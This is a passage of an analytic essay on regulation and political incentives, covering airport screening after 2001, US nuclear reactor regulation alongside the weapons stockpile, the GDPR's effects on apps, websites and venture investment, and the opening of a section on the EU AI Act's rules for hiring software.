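The rule that passengers remove their shoes lasted much longer than the alarm that produced it. Screeners began asking passengers to do this after Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoes on a flight in December 2001. The TSA made it a formal requirement in 2006 and ended it in July 2025, by which time many other countries had dropped similar rules, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*. In Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem credits new technology and additional layers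 of screening for the change. She may be right, but a desire to avoid blame would also explain why nobody wanted to repeal the rule earlier. Meanwhile, keeping shoes on had become a selling point for PreCheck, the TSA's own paid program, and for the private company Clear.

### The case for visible security

Undercover tests measure how often screeners catch weapons, but not how many people never tried to bring one because they expected to get caught. Deterrence is also a reason to make security visible, since people can't be deterred by an informer they don't know about. No terrorist has brought down a US airliner since 2001. That could be because visible security deterred attacks, because informers stopped the plots, or because very few people would have tried anyway, and I don't think the public evidence can separate these explanations. Someone deterred from attacking a plane may also attack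 a train instead.

Reassurance is valuable too. WashU, where Bueno de Mesquita then worked, quotes him on a different study as saying security is determined "not only by physical facts, but also by perceptions". A checkpoint that persuades a nervous traveler to fly instead of drive may save a life even if it never finds a weapon. In a 2004 poll that Blalock and colleagues cite, 59% of respondents said they felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones.

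The passenger numbers offer little support for this. Replacing private screeners with federal ones had no clear effect on how many people flew, and bag screening reduced the number. Any reassurance from bag screening must have been too small to make up for the inconvenience, at least in the first months. But the study compared airports with one another, so it wouldn't show whether the whole program made people across the country more willing to fly.

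Governments also adopted measures that did not delay passengers. INFORMS's *Safer Skies* (2008) lists reinforced cockpit doors and more air marshals among the changes after 2001, and the FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to install the new doors. These measures count against the idea that governments do only what voters notice. They are easier to reconcile with Bueno de Mesquita's model, which predicts too much spending on visible measures but does not rule out others. Cockpit doors are a poor example of hidden effort, though, because pilots and journalists can easily check whether an airline has installed them.

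### When an inspector can help

The visible-effort model applies only when voters can't judge hidden work and no trusted body reports on it. In the example with planes and trains, an auditor could confirm that the government had spent $40 million on informers. Voters could then stop insisting on $60 million of checkpoints, and expected deaths would fall from 60 to 40.

American airport security does have an auditor, the inspector general whose investigators ran the 2015 tests, and that office continues to find problems that passengers can't see. In November, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors had found the TSA failing to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports, so that some workers kept active security badges for months despite disqualifying notices. A month earlier, Wilkinson (2026), in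 *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*, described weaknesses that could let an attacker into the agency's networks. The model would predict this kind of neglect, but these findings aren't strong evidence for it, because auditors look for failures and found plenty at the checkpoints as well.

An inspector also has to be able to tell the public something useful. Anyone can understand 67 failures in 70 tests. When Roth reported on the next round, he told Congress that the TSA hadn't really improved, but he couldn't discuss the specifics in public, so voters had no new figure to compare with the old one. A regulator of AI developers could have the same problem, since fully describing how a model failed a security test might help someone attack it.

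Good information might not prevent poor security policy. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a minority community and a voter who all want to prevent attacks and have the same information. Voter pressure leads the government to step up the measures it controls directly. The community then cooperates less, and security may get worse. An inspector couldn't fix this, because the voter already knows what the government knows.

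## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear reactors and nuclear warheads rely on the same physics but serve opposite purposes, and the United States treated them very differently. Utilities ordered no new reactors from 1979 until the end of the century, while the military kept more than 20,000 warheads through 1990. This looks like a precedent for the worry that AI rules will burden everyday uses without slowing frontier development, because the government seems to have burdened the useful application of nuclear technology while the dangerous one grew.

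### Reactors and warheads side by side

The table below combines reactor figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* with warhead counts from two U.S. Department of Energy releases, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | US warheads at end of period |
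|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1959 | 15 | 0 | 12,298 |
| 1960–1964 | 7 | 0 | 29,463 |
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 0 | 27,552 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 28,537 |
| 1975–1979 | 13 | 43 | 24,138 |
| 1980–1984 | 0 | 54 | 23,459 |
| 1985–1989 | 0 | 7 | 22,217 |

The dates don't fit well with the idea that regulation held back nuclear power while the weapons buildup continued. The US arsenal grew fastest between 1955 and 1965, from 2,422 warheads to 31,139, while the government was urging utilities to build reactors. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to 4 in 1975. The number of US warheads fell slowly during the long collapse of the reactor business.

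Warhead counts are a crude measure of danger, since later missiles were more accurate and many carried several warheads. The world total kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,300, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. But most of the late growth was Soviet, and American reactor rules could not have affected it.

The public also kept its nuclear electricity. Plants that utilities had already ordered continued to open, and the nuclear share of US electricity rose from 4.5% in 1973 to 19% in 1990. But the public lost the plants that utilities cancelled or never ordered, along with a great deal of money. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, gives average "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. In 2006 dollars, a 1,000-megawatt plant begun in 1966 or 1967 cost about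 $1.3 billion, and one begun in 1974 or 1975 cost about $4.8 billion. On average, the final cost was about three times what the utility had projected. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), a longtime critic of the industry, estimated that overruns on completed plants cost electricity customers well over $200 billion.

### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in and required the AEC both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In an official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these two duties proved incompatible within one agency.

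At first, the AEC usually put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor, a fast breeder, on Lake Erie. The AEC gave them a construction permit despite the reservations of its own panel of safety experts.

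A reactor needs an emergency system that floods the core with water if a main cooling pipe breaks. In late 1970, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho began testing this on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result didn't prove real systems would fail. Still, the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency.

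The AEC hid what it knew from Congress, which fits Laffont and Tirole's model of a captured agency more closely than anything in the 737 MAX case. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, but the AEC had its own reasons for silence. Its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor, and the agency had already moved money from safety research into that program. Industry lobbying may have made little difference to an agency that already had a legal duty to help the industry grow.

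Environmentalists attacked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) over the warm water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes. The AEC said it had no legal power over heat, and it opposed bills that would have given it that power unless coal plants faced the same rule. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and a separate energy agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and weapons. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces the split in detail.

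The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't have started the fall in reactor orders, because utilities had cancelled 16 reactors before it opened and new orders had already dropped by a third in 1974. The commission could have helped prevent a recovery.

### How "as low as reasonably achievable" can raise costs

A fixed radiation limit doesn't require a plant that meets it to reduce its releases any further. From 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission's limit for any member of the public was 0.5 rem a year (the rem measures a dose by its biological effect). Plants met it easily. In 1968, most released less than 3% of the radioactivity they were allowed to release in liquids and less than 1% of what they were allowed in gases.

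In 1969 two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued that the limit was far too lax. They estimated that if every American received the permitted average dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. Most radiation experts sided with the AEC, which pointed out that the whole country couldn't receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. But the AEC soon also required plants to keep releases as low as practicable, and in 1975 the wording became "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. A plant whose releases were already at 1% of the limit now had to consider whether it could reasonably cut them to 0.5%.

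That duty has no fixed endpoint, because radiation experts had assumed since the 1940s that no dose is certifiably safe. On that assumption, every reduction has some benefit, and the only question is whether it costs too much. Critics of ALARA say that this penalizes cost savings, because when a builder makes plants cheaper, the owner can afford more protection and it becomes harder to call that protection unreasonable.

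The NRC did limit how much plants had to spend to reduce routine releases. In 1975 it valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000. (Ten people who each receive a tenth of a rem have together received one person-rem.) Suppose a filter costs $50,000 a year and prevents 100 person-rem in that time. That is $500 per person-rem, so the plant should install it. The plant can refuse a second filter that costs the same but prevents only 10 person-rem, because that works out to $5,000 per person-rem.

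The same calculation is much harder for accidents. Nobody in the 1970s could say with confidence how many person-rem a better emergency pump or an extra weld inspection would prevent, because nobody knew how likely a meltdown was. Much of the expensive work at nuclear plants was meant to reduce the risk of accidents, so ALARA's rule on routine releases probably accounted for little of the cost increase.

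### How much of the cost came from regulation

Some of the increase reflects initial prices that were too low. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other buyers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Utilities then ordered plants much larger than anyone had run. By the time Oyster Creek opened in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 bigger reactors. Larger cores give off more heat after they shut down, and experts could no longer assume that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold if a core melted. The AEC had to work out new safety requirements while its caseload grew about 12 times as fast as its staff. This regulation followed from the industry's decision to build large plants before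 it had experience with them.

Comparing countries is one way to separate the effect of the technology on costs from the effect of its national setting. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other places, and in some countries and periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If they are right, something about the United States made costs rise so fast there. Strict regulation could be the cause, but so could the many separate utilities, which each ordered their own variation on a design.

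In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the study selects its data, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures, and that overnight costs leave out interest. Interest adds a lot to the cost of slow projects. At 8% a year, a plant with an overnight cost of $3 billion costs about $3.7 billion if the builder spends the money evenly over 5 years, and about $4.9 billion over 12 years. This objection weakens the study's optimism about nuclear costs, but it doesn't show that regulators weren't to blame, because if licensing caused delays, overnight costs would leave out much of the added expense.

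*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the US construction cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. A government database cited in the paper puts new safety rules first among the causes of the rise in indirect costs, but it also lists rework, poor planning and low morale, so the 72% does not measure regulation's share.

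They then modeled the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work, about 30% to research and design changes, and most of the rest to declining performance by construction crews. In one survey of six plants, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27% of their unproductive time, and those shortages have little to do with safety rules.

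The 30% figure covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which made up 3% to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. It also leaves out safety work counted elsewhere. Westinghouse redesigned the containment partly so that air could cool it in an emergency without an operator's help, and Eash-Gates and colleagues count this under research. They acknowledge that nobody can cleanly separate safety from the other aims of a redesign. For the containment building, 30% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, and there is no comparable figure for whole plants. Their data also begin in 1976, after orders had collapsed.

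Ted Nordhaus argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that delays after the Three Mile Island accident sent costs soaring at plants then under construction, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result. About half of a reactor's core melted in the accident, which happened in Pennsylvania in March 1979. His claim about costs is well supported. More than 40 projects were under way, and their overruns exceeded 250%. But his explanation of why building stopped has the order wrong, because utilities placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978, and 53 of the 124 cancellations came before 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists points to slower growth in electricity demand as well as rising costs. Demand had been doubling every decade in the 1960s, and utilities that had ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue no longer needed them.

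Regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most of the increase. Environmentalists, dissenting scientists and some state governments pushed for stricter rules, while reactor makers and utilities mostly complained about them, so this wasn't protective capture. Coal plants gained from having a weaker competitor, but that alone isn't evidence that coal companies shaped the rules.

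### Faster licences since 2024

The federal government has since moved back toward promoting nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and wouldn't unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. It directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. When government funding lapsed in 2025, the NRC suspended normal operations but kept working on the order, according to a notice on its web page for Wellock and Boyle's history.

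The NRC's new mission resembles the AEC's old aim, which the NRC describes as protecting the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Other agencies remain responsible for promoting nuclear power, so the NRC doesn't have the AEC's direct conflict of interest, but a fixed deadline could lead its staff to approve a design they have doubts about.

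Faster licensing may not make reactors much cheaper. In 1989 the NRC created a process that let utilities settle more safety questions before construction, because changes to half-built plants had caused many earlier cost overruns. Two projects went ahead under it. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned construction in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and the expected cost of the Vogtle expansion in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Crews at the two sites placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. The builders had little recent experience, so a country that built reactors regularly might benefit more from the same reform.

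### What drove the arms race and what restrained it

The NRC has no power over warheads, and before 1975 the AEC's licensing staff had none either. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) attributes the American build-up to rivalry among the armed services, faith in technical superiority, and an idea of deterrence so loose that it could justify almost any weapon. In the 1950s an Army general told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. The government built warheads because it wanted them, so the cost of power reactors would have made no difference.

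Nuclear weapons did affect the regulation of civilian nuclear power in one way. In the 1950s, open-air weapons tests spread radioactive fallout over populated areas, and the public became frightened of small doses of radiation from any source. Expert committees lowered their recommended limits, and the AEC applied the new limits to civilian plants from 1961. The first widespread protests against power plants followed. This is the closest the nuclear case comes to a government restricting civilian power because of fear of weapons, although plants met the new limits so easily that the direct cost was probably small.

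In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. The treaty ended most of the fallout from testing but let them keep testing underground, and the US arsenal grew by 3,122 warheads before it peaked in 1967.

The spread of weapons to new countries was easier to restrain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the recognized nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Fifty years later Norris counted nine, including the United States. USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have*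 recounts that by then South Africa had dismantled its weapons, and Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine had given up those left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had a reason to sound alarming, so the treaty can't be credited with the whole gap between nine and twenty. Many countries didn't build nuclear weapons because an ally's weapons protected them or because a bomb would have cost too much. Inspectors also missed secret programs in Iraq, North Korea and Libya for a time. But if the restraints did nothing, it is hard to explain why the forecast for 1970 still hadn't come true in 2013.

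The treaty did much less to limit countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile grew for another 16 years after it took effect. Later agreements between Washington and Moscow did more, and the U.S. Department of Energy says many American warheads were retired because of treaties and unilateral commitments. By September 2023 the US stockpile was 88% below its peak.

### Why AI is a harder case

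Nuclear history is weak evidence that governments restrict useful technology as a substitute for restraining dangerous technology, because they used reactor rules to address reactor accidents and arms agreements to address weapons. It does show that a useful technology can become very expensive without slowing a related dangerous one, provided that the two have separate customers and budgets. For example, cancelling a power plant took no money from the weapons laboratories.

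AI companies often use the same chips, staff and revenue to serve ordinary customers and to build more capable systems, so a rule that made chatbots much less useful could also slow frontier development. Likewise, a cap on computing power for frontier development could make everyday AI worse or more expensive. Missile cuts by Washington and Moscow, by contrast, did not raise any household's electricity bill.

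Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that this makes lasting restraint on AI development politically unsustainable. Opponents of nuclear arms control were mostly a limited group with a stake in weapons, but Koonin expects doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers to resist limits on AI. He notes that public anger in the United States is mostly about how people use AI, and he thinks rules on use are workable. If he's right, governments could end up with many rules on AI use and few effective rules on models, even without regulatory capture or politicians who only want to appear active. His argument is more convincing against a broad, permanent limit than against a narrow one. A pause in the largest training runs would let people keep the tools they already have, and they might not miss improvements they hadn't seen.

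Koonin also doubts that inspectors could enforce an agreement on AI. Bomb programs need enrichment plants or reactors, and nuclear tests shake the ground, but a data center training a language model can look like one forecasting the weather. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on rented computers, which is well below the frontier. The largest training runs need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can find, and advanced chips whose export governments can control, but it is harder for inspectors to learn what the chips are computing.

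The Non-Proliferation Treaty's central bargain would also be difficult to copy for AI. It offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons, and it depends on keeping the two apart. Efforts to do so have sometimes failed. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that received advanced AI chips for its hospitals and schools could use the same chips to train a frontier model, without building a separate facility comparable to a nuclear weapons plant.

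## The EU's data protection law and its effect on apps, websites and large platforms

A weather app needs its user's location to show the right forecast, but it can also sell that personal data to advertisers. European Union lawmakers intended the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, to limit the second kind of use without preventing the first. The evidence supports part of critics' complaint that the law burdened small firms most, helped Google and Facebook gain on their rivals, and makes people dismiss a banner whenever they open a website.

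### What the law requires, and why size matters

The GDPR covers all data relating to a person, including the cookie identifiers that let a website recognize a returning browser. It also applies to firms outside the EU if they target people who live there. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, sets out the main duties. A firm needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The most relevant for business are consent, a contract (a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel) and "legitimate interest", which the firm has to weigh against the person's privacy. People can ask to see, correct, delete or take away their data. The firm has to collect no more than it needs, protect what it holds, and tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours. Many firms also need a data protection officer. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever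 is greater. (Italy's regulator used the same law against ChatGPT in 2023.)

Much of the work of complying with the law costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. A lawyer writes one privacy policy, and a programmer builds one tool for deleting accounts. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked for such costs in the accounts of about 277,000 patenting firms outside the EU. After 2018, the technology firms most exposed to European consumers had higher one-off expenses but no increase in ordinary operating costs. Their wage bills rose, and their profits were 2.1% lower, though that effect faded after about a year.

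Suppose compliance costs €100,000. That is a modest figure, since 74% of small and medium-sized organizations told DataGrail, a seller of privacy software, that they had spent more than $100,000. It would be 20% of annual revenue for an app maker that takes in €500,000 a year, but 0.0002% for a platform that takes in €50 billion.

A platform's actual compliance bill would be much larger, because it has more products and handles more data. Facebook hired about 1,000 people in response to the law. They would cost about €99 million a year if each earned roughly €99,000, the average base salary for an EU privacy professional in 2023. That is about 0.2% of the example platform's revenue. The platform could therefore spend almost a thousand times as much as the app maker, and the share of revenue it spent would still be only a hundredth of the app maker's.

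The maximum fine is also harsher for small firms. The app maker could in theory owe 40 times its annual revenue, while the platform could owe at most 4%. In practice, most of the fines that regulators had made public by September 2022 were €10,000 or less.

Frey and Presidente tested whether the law hurt small firms more. When they measured size by number of employees, profits fell about 2 percentage points more at small firms, but when they measured it by sales there was no difference. Their data include few small firms, so this is weak evidence that the law hurt them more.

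### Apps that disappeared and apps that nobody launched

The number of apps in Google's Play Store fell by about a third during 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps there between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when the law took effect.

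Users didn't lose much from these exits, because the apps that left around that time made up only about 3.3% of usage. Janßen and colleagues worry more about apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the failures. Before the law, about 5 in every 100 new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year. If only failures had disappeared, every 100 new apps would have become 53, still with 5 successes. But the number of successes fell by 40%, leaving 3. From this pattern and a model of how readily people swap one app for another, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by 32%, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

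Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and it was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, not much more than before.

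Janßen and colleagues argued that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to matter. They also pointed out that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that didn't ask for it, but Google's purge could have produced the same difference. About 42% of apps from EU developers left within a year, while the share in six countries outside the EU ranged from 38% to 50%, so either the law affected developers almost everywhere or something else was happening worldwide.

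The fall in new apps is better evidence against the law, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't be the reason. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably kept useful apps off the market, but the 32% estimate depends on the assumption that the law caused the whole decline in launches.

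### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

A typical website relies on outside suppliers to sell its advertising space, count its visitors or play its videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used a program that opened the home pages of 27,303 popular websites 14 times during 2018, appearing as a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. The average number of suppliers fell 15%, from 14.5 just before the law took effect to 12.4 a week later, with most of the drop coming within days of the deadline.

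The suppliers that remained were more often the biggest ones. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. Four equal companies give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index for all suppliers together rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. Both figures are low, partly because the calculation treats very different services as one market. The rise came from Google and Facebook, without which the index would have fallen by 6%. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

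Google and Facebook lost customers too, but their rivals lost proportionally more. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices or revenue.

By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to about their starting levels. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, sites still used 6.3% fewer suppliers and the index was 6.3% higher. The long-run figures are hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers every year before the law and might have added more in 2018 without it. The short-run drop is more certain. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, which follows more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after, also reports fewer contacts with suppliers and a more concentrated market. Contacts fell even at websites that the law didn't cover.

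### Fewer investments in European start-ups

*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021) describes a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 30.3% for ventures up to three years old, as one would expect if the law was responsible.

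If investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison would count each deal twice, as a European loss and an American gain, but this double counting can't be the main explanation, because a comparison with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, gave similar results. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, found that American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European deal or to fund one alone. Young firms, which might have challenged the large platforms, therefore found it harder to raise money, in addition to facing higher costs.

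### How much tracking fell

These losses should be weighed against any reduction in the use of personal data, which was the law's aim. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied a company that collects browsing data from travel websites to target offers. After the law took effect, the company collected data on 12.5% fewer consumers, apparently because some people refused consent.

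The data the company still had became more valuable. Before the law, someone who wanted privacy might have deleted her browser's cookies after each visit, so four visits would have looked like four different people. Once the law let her refuse tracking altogether, those four false customers disappeared from the records. The company could follow the remaining people for longer, and advertisers paid more for each of them. This made up for some of the lost revenue. Aridor and colleagues describe this as a side effect on people who consent, because they become easier to predict when others opt out.

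Refusals also complicate estimates of what the law cost businesses. Recorded visits and sales on websites that used Adobe's measurement software fell by about 12%. In a Stanford policy brief, Goldberg, who worked on that study, explains that the drop would be a sign of privacy protection if it came entirely from visitors Adobe could no longer record, but a sign of economic harm if the visitors themselves had gone.

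Other changes were modest or hard to value. The share of new Android apps requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the law to 44% after it, though it had already been falling. In the law's second year, however, European firms stored 26% less data on Microsoft's cloud service, relative to American firms. Polish students surveyed before the law took effect valued four of its rights at a combined €6.50 a month, but annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in their sense of control over their data.

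### Consent banners as symbolic regulation

EU regulators think websites should normally get visitors' consent before advertisers track them. The consent requirement for cookies comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, but the GDPR sets the standard for consent. Consent has to be a clear act, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The site must name every company that will receive the data and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

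Most sites that asked for consent in 2018 made tracking the default, although the law requires it to be off by default. According to Johnson and colleagues, a visitor could usually click "OK" to accept everything or "More Options" to start refusing particular companies or purposes.

Many sites connected visitors to outside suppliers without waiting for consent. The program that Johnson and colleagues used never clicked on a banner, yet the average site connected it to more than 12 suppliers a week after the deadline and almost 15 by the end of the year. Some of those connections may have been lawful, such as those to a company that only supplied fonts, but about half of the suppliers had been placing cookies before the law. Installing consent software didn't make sites more likely to hold back all their suppliers until the visitor agreed. The Irish regulator, which audited 38 popular websites,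 and its Dutch counterpart both reported that sites were still widely loading suppliers before consent in 2019.

Websites had a financial reason to take the risk. In some research, an advertisement sells for about twice as much when it comes with an identifier that tracks the user from site to site. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. In a survey that year, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

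The banners of 2018 therefore came close to symbolic regulation. They were visible to everyone and wasted a little of everyone's time, while most of the tracking continued. But lawmakers had set a standard that would have made refusing easy. Websites adopted something much weaker, and regulators were slow to object. The travel data suggests that refusing did make a difference when a site respected the choice. The rule failed mostly because of weak enforcement, not because politicians wrote it for show.

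### Who wanted the law, and who wants to keep the banners

The advantage that Google and Facebook gained over smaller suppliers would be protective capture only if large firms had sought the law, or its most expensive requirements, for that purpose. The studies above measure the law's effects and don't establish who asked for it. Their findings about the large platforms' interests mostly suggest that the platforms had reason to oppose it. Google and Facebook depended on advertising revenue, and a strict consent rule threatened their access to the data that made their advertising valuable. Facebook doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017, but the EU had passed the law in April 2016, so the increase can't have influenced the text.

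*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) found that American firms exposed to the law lost between 0.7% and 1.1% of their market value in a single week, relative to unexposed firms. Investors therefore didn't expect the law to benefit big business in general, but because the figure is an average, they could still have expected a few of the largest firms to gain.

Regulators also fined the largest platforms most heavily. By September 2022 they had announced fines of about €2 billion, and the seven largest were all against Amazon, Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Google. In May 2023 they fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine up to then, for processing European users' data in the United States. A company can pay such fines and still gain on its rivals, but regulators working for the platforms would be unlikely to impose them.

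A simpler explanation is that websites wanted to reduce their own legal risk. They kept the suppliers they thought were best or most likely to comply, and these were usually the largest. The platforms could have benefited from that caution without asking for it.

Evidence of industry influence is better for a recent attempt to get rid of the banners. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that was pitched as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). One provision, Article 88b, would have let people express their choice once, through their browser, instead of on every site. In June 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"; Dachwitz, 2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states'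 governments, wanted to delete the article after intensive lobbying. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) also attributes the deletion to lobbying by Google. The 19 groups are digital rights organizations that consider the article the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

The Council's position, agreed on October 21, 2026, places no duty on browsers. A site would have to wait four months before asking again for consent from someone who had refused, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. It would also no longer need consent for some cookies, such as those that limit how often a person sees the same advertisement. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that governments want fewer banners, but not too few.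 The text would also confirm that developers can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Many already do this, although its legality has been disputed. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and then has to negotiate with the Council.

The deletion of Article 88b looks more like weakening capture than anything known about the original law, because the text changed between drafts and journalists have reported that Google lobbied for the change. If it was capture, a nuisance to ordinary users survived because companies make money from it, not because politicians wanted to be seen acting. The evidence isn't proof, because the governments may have had their own reasons, such as protecting newspapers that depend on advertising, and might have deleted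 the article without Google's lobbying.

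## The EU AI Act: rules for uses and rules for models

The Digital Omnibus, the package that included the fix for cookie banners, also proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, and those changes became law in July 2026. The Act, which dates from 2024, has use rules for firms that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and model rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The EU postponed most of the use rules and began to enforce the model rules, which is the opposite of what one would expect if governments prefer to burden everyday uses and leave frontier development alone.

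### What a seller of hiring software has to do

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter rules for those that could do more harm. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. It also describes a "high-risk" category, which covers software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. Most other uses carry few duties or none, though people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

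Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to:

- look for risks throughout the product's life, and check its training data for errors and bias;
- write detailed technical documentation and instructions for employers;
- build the software so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule it;
- test its accuracy and security;
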